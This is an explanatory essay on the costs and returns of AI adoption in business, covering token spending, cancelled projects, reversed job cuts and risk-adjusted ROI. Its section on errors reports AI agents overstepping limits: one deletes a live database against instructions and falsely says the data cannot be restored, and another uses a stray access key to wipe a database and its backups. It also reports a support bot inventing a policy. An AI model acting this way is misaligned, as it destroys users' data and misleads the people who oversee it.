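The price of a token has fallen by more than 90% since 2023, but spending on language models has doubled since late 2025, according to an index cited in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026). The consultancy Bain found that token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while use grew by 450%, to 5.5 times its earlier level, so the total bill rose to 0.5 × 5.5 = 2.75 times what it had been. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more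 coal as steam engines became more efficient.

Agents are a large part of the reason. An agent works in steps, and at each step the model usually has to process everything that came before. If each step adds k tokens, an agent that takes n steps processes:

tokens processed = k × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

Suppose each step adds 5,000 tokens and the supplier charges $3 per million tokens. Many suppliers charge less for text that the model has recently processed (prompt caching). In the table, repeated text is assumed to cost a tenth of the normal price.

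| Steps | Tokens processed | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 275,000 | $0.83 | $0.22 |
| 40 | 4,100,000 | $12.30 | $1.77 |

A task with four times as many steps costs about 15 times as much without caching and 8 times as much with it. Two firms with the same number of users can therefore have very different bills.

Uber is the best-documented case. It ranked teams on an internal leaderboard by how much they used AI, and spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to Fortune (2026). Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that it was hard to connect the spending with more useful features for customers. Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The limit still allows each employee $18,000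 a year per tool, 50 times the price of the $360 office assistant in the earlier example.

By August, Uber had cut its cost per token while four times as many employees used the most advanced tools, according to its chief technology officer. Its engineers had improved caching, changed the default model and started seeing their hourly AI costs. He did not say whether Uber was using more or less computing overall.

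Other companies also changed course. Meta and AT&T limited staff use and Amazon dropped its leaderboard (Constantin, 2026, *Tokenminimizing*). One employee spent more than $150,000 in a month, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). Accenture asked staff to stop using AI for basic tasks (IT Pro, *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*). A leaked memo later put its central funding for Claude at $29 per person per month, although some staff had been spending up to $1,000 (Waterschoot, 2026, *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*). Accenture said the $29 was not a firm limit but an illustration of one part of its funding approach.

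Surveys differ on how common such limits are. McKinsey's figure was about one in five, but Kelly (2026) reports in *AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise* that 89% of IT leaders in a survey for Cloudera had scaled back or redesigned AI plans because of token costs. A firm that only moved a task to a cheaper model could count in Cloudera's figure but not in McKinsey's. Cloudera sells data and AI software, so it has an interest in companies rethinking their systems.

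Reaching a spending limit does not prove that an investment was bad. Tinkoff and colleagues found that high performers were about three times as likely as other respondents to say that cost had constrained their use of coding agents. Of all respondents, 60% expected their organisation to invest more in AI over the next year.

### Abandoned projects

In a 2025 survey, the financial data company S&P Global found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17% a year earlier. The average organisation scrapped 46% of its projects after the proof of concept, an early test of whether an idea can work. According to CIO Dive, the more than 1,000 respondents in North America and Europe named cost, data privacy and security as the main obstacles. Hale (2026) reported in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* that over half of firms had abandoned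 AI projects because their goals were unclear.

These rates are a poor guide to the money lost. In the earlier example, a company starts 20 projects, completes the best five and ends the other 75% early by design, at a cost of $15,000 each, or $225,000 in total. A company that abandons one $500,000 deployment loses more than twice as much.

In the best-known forecast, the research company Gartner (2025) predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or weak risk controls. Gartner published a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees alongside the forecast, but the poll was about how much their organisations had invested, so it is little evidence for the 40% figure. Gartner analyst Anushree Verma also blamed AI models that could not pursue complicated goals on their own. That reason is weaker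 now because agents have improved so much.

The forecast still has a year to run, and Gartner's Japanese arm repeated it in August 2026, according to DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026). The evidence since 2025 is mixed. *Global AI Pulse* (2026), a survey of 2,145 senior leaders by the accountancy and consulting firm KPMG, found that 49% of organisations had scaled back, delayed or paused agents when costs began to outweigh value, though none of these is the same as cancelling. Yet in McKinsey's survey, many more large companies were scaling agents than a year before. Firms may well be dropping many agent projects while expanding the ones that work.

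In a narrower survey by Gartner (2026), 782 leaders of IT operations reported in late 2025 that 28% of their uses of AI fully succeeded and 20% failed outright, which leaves about half in between. For cancellations to reach 40%, firms would have to cancel all the failures and nearly two in five of the uses in between. But the survey covers all kinds of AI, and agents that manage work across several systems were among the most common failures.

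### Job cuts that companies reversed

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, stopped hiring in late 2023. In early 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. Its workforce fell from about 5,500 to 3,400 in two years, mostly because it did not replace people who left. In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". The company began recruiting people for customer service again so that customers could always reach a person.

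This was only a partial reversal. Klarna kept the assistant, and said later in 2025 that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna's mistake was apparently taking AI adoption too far, rather than adopting AI at all.

Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, made a clearer mistake. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice assistant, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said that calls were actually rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised. It said that it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors and that the jobs were not redundant.

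Reversing a job cut is expensive even when customers notice nothing. If severance costs four months' pay and recruiting and training a replacement costs six, a firm that cuts a job and restores it within ten months loses money even if the AI did the work perfectly in the meantime. Commonwealth Bank probably avoided most of this cost by reversing its decision within weeks.

Regret may be common among firms that cut jobs because of AI. In a 2025 survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, 39% of business leaders said they had made staff redundant because of AI, and 55% of those thought they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. McKinsey's survey respondents reported far fewer AI-related job cuts than they had expected, and 39% now expect AI to reduce their organisation's staff in the coming year.

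### Errors and security failures

Some of the clearest failures happened when an AI agent had permission to change a live system. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to make no changes. It then told him he could not restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically.

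A similar failure occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, said a coding agent had found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database, along with the backups stored with it, in nine seconds. The hosting company later recovered the data.

AI can also interrupt services at large companies. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that customers of Amazon's cloud business in part of China had lost a cost-tracking tool for 13 hours in December 2025. Engineers had let an AI coding tool make changes, and it deleted and rebuilt the system. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad permissions, not the AI.

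Other failures misled customers. In April 2025 a support bot for the code editor Cursor falsely told customers that company policy limited each subscription to one device. Some cancelled before the company corrected the error. In October Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of an Australian government contract worth about A$440,000, after its report, prepared using a language model, was found to cite research that did not exist.

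In the largest security incident of this kind, in August 2025, attackers stole access keys belonging to Drift, an AI chat tool that companies put on their websites, and used them to copy data from the customer records systems connected to it. Google estimated that the theft could have affected more than 700 organisations. The risk came from the chatbot's connection to sensitive data, not from any error it made, and each new tool a firm connects adds to that risk.

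Few companies publish what such failures cost. The Star's *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025) reports that the accountancy firm EY surveyed 975 executives at companies with sales above $1 billion. Most of their companies had lost money because of AI risks, and EY put the combined loss at $4.4 billion. That averages about $4.5 million per company surveyed, less than 0.5% of annual sales even for the smallest. These are executives' own estimates, and EY sells help with managing AI risk.

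### Putting the risk into the ROI

A firm can include a possible failure in its ROI by multiplying the probability of the failure by the loss it would cause:

ROI = (gains − costs − probability × loss) ÷ costs

Suppose an AI system that decides customers' refunds gains a firm $300,000 a year and costs $200,000. The firm thinks there is a 5% chance each year of a failure that costs $1 million, such as a flaw that lets fraudsters claim refunds, so the expected loss is $50,000 a year. For another $20,000 a year, staff could approve every large refund, which would lower the chance of failure to 1%.

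| Case | Gains | Costs | Expected loss | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the risk | $300,000 | $200,000 | $0 | +50% |
| 5% chance of failure | $300,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 | +25% |
| Staff approve large refunds, 1% chance | $300,000 | $220,000 | $10,000 | about +32% |

The approvals are worth paying for once the firm counts the expected loss, even though they lower its ROI from 50% to 36% when it leaves that risk out of the calculation.

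Without approvals, the firm's 25% return is an average. In 19 years out of 20 it would see a return of 50%, and in the other it would lose four and a half times what it spent. A small firm that could not survive a $1 million loss should limit the possible loss or insure against it, whatever the average return.

The probability of a serious failure is hard to estimate, even after a successful pilot. If a pilot handles n cases without a serious failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. After 100 refunds without a serious failure, the rate could be as high as about 3%, or 300 failures in every 10,000 refunds.

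### The cost of waiting

Advocates of speed reply that delay also has an expected cost, though it doesn't appear on an invoice. EY's *The reckoning over AI cost and value has begun* describes leaders weighing the price of change against "the cost of inaction". Gartner (2026) reported in November that companies' top five emerging risks had two new AI entries, miscalculating their AI strategy and losing ground to competitors that use AI.

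The same formula can estimate the cost of delay. If the firm in the example waits a year, it gives up an expected profit of $70,000, after approvals and expected losses. If there is also a 10% chance that rivals with faster refunds take customers worth $400,000 in profit, waiting has a further expected cost of $40,000. The total, $110,000, is larger than the expected loss from failure. But this result depends on a guess about rivals, and on the AI already being good enough to make the $70,000.

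Advocates also argue that firms can learn cheaply from failures in small trials, which is often true. If the firm sent only 5% of refund requests to the AI, the same flaw might cost $50,000 instead of $1 million. Uber learned to cut its cost per token within months, but it could probably have learned this from one department without spending the whole company's budget.

But a trial with few users can still do great damage. Lemkin was one person experimenting, and his agent could delete everything. A trial limits the damage only if the AI has access to little that matters, such as a copy of the database instead of the real one.

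### Speed or poor management?

One way to separate the two is to ask whether the firm would have avoided the loss by doing the same thing a year later. By this test, speed was partly to blame for Lemkin's loss, since Replit soon added a safeguard that would probably have prevented it. Speed also raised costs for firms that bought tokens early, and it does so for firms that build a system around one AI model and then have to rebuild it for the next.

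Much of the overspending had little to do with how fast organisations adopted AI. A company that rewards staff for using as many tokens as possible will waste money whenever it adopts AI. KPMG found that only 35% of organisations could fully see what their AI cost to run, yet nearly two-thirds would consider incentives for staff to use it more. In Gartner (2026), a survey of 1,303 people published in September, about 11% did not know what their department had spent on AI in 2025, and 85% of department heads planned to spend more in 2026. Deloitte's invented references also had little to do with speed, because a firm has to check the references in its reports however long it has used AI.

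According to KPMG (2026), 15% of organisations that could fully see their AI costs had established returns, compared with 3% of the rest. Tracking costs may not have produced those returns, since well-managed firms probably both track their costs and earn returns, and a firm has to know its costs before it can establish a return.

Commonwealth Bank's mistake was deciding on job cuts too quickly, not adopting AI too quickly. It could have introduced the voice assistant just as fast and tracked call numbers for six months before deciding how many staff it needed. Keeping 45 people for that time would have cost far less than discovering the error after they had left.

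Haste is only part of the reason some AI projects fail. Many of the IT leaders in Gartner's survey who had seen an AI project fail said they had expected too much, too fast. But 38% blamed poor or missing data and 38% said skills gaps were still holding them back, and waiting alone fixes neither problem.

Careful management can also slow adoption more than it needs to. *Rising token costs and governance force AI adoption strategy rethink* (Tredger, 2026) reports a Cloudera survey in which 75% of respondents in Europe, the Middle East and Africa named governance as a barrier to AI, and 45% named token and other running costs. A Cloudera manager told Tredger that staff often approve data sources and access by hand for each project, and may have to repeat this for every cloud service. A firm that sets rules for data sources and access once and reuses them can start its next project sooner without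 giving an agent more access than it needs.
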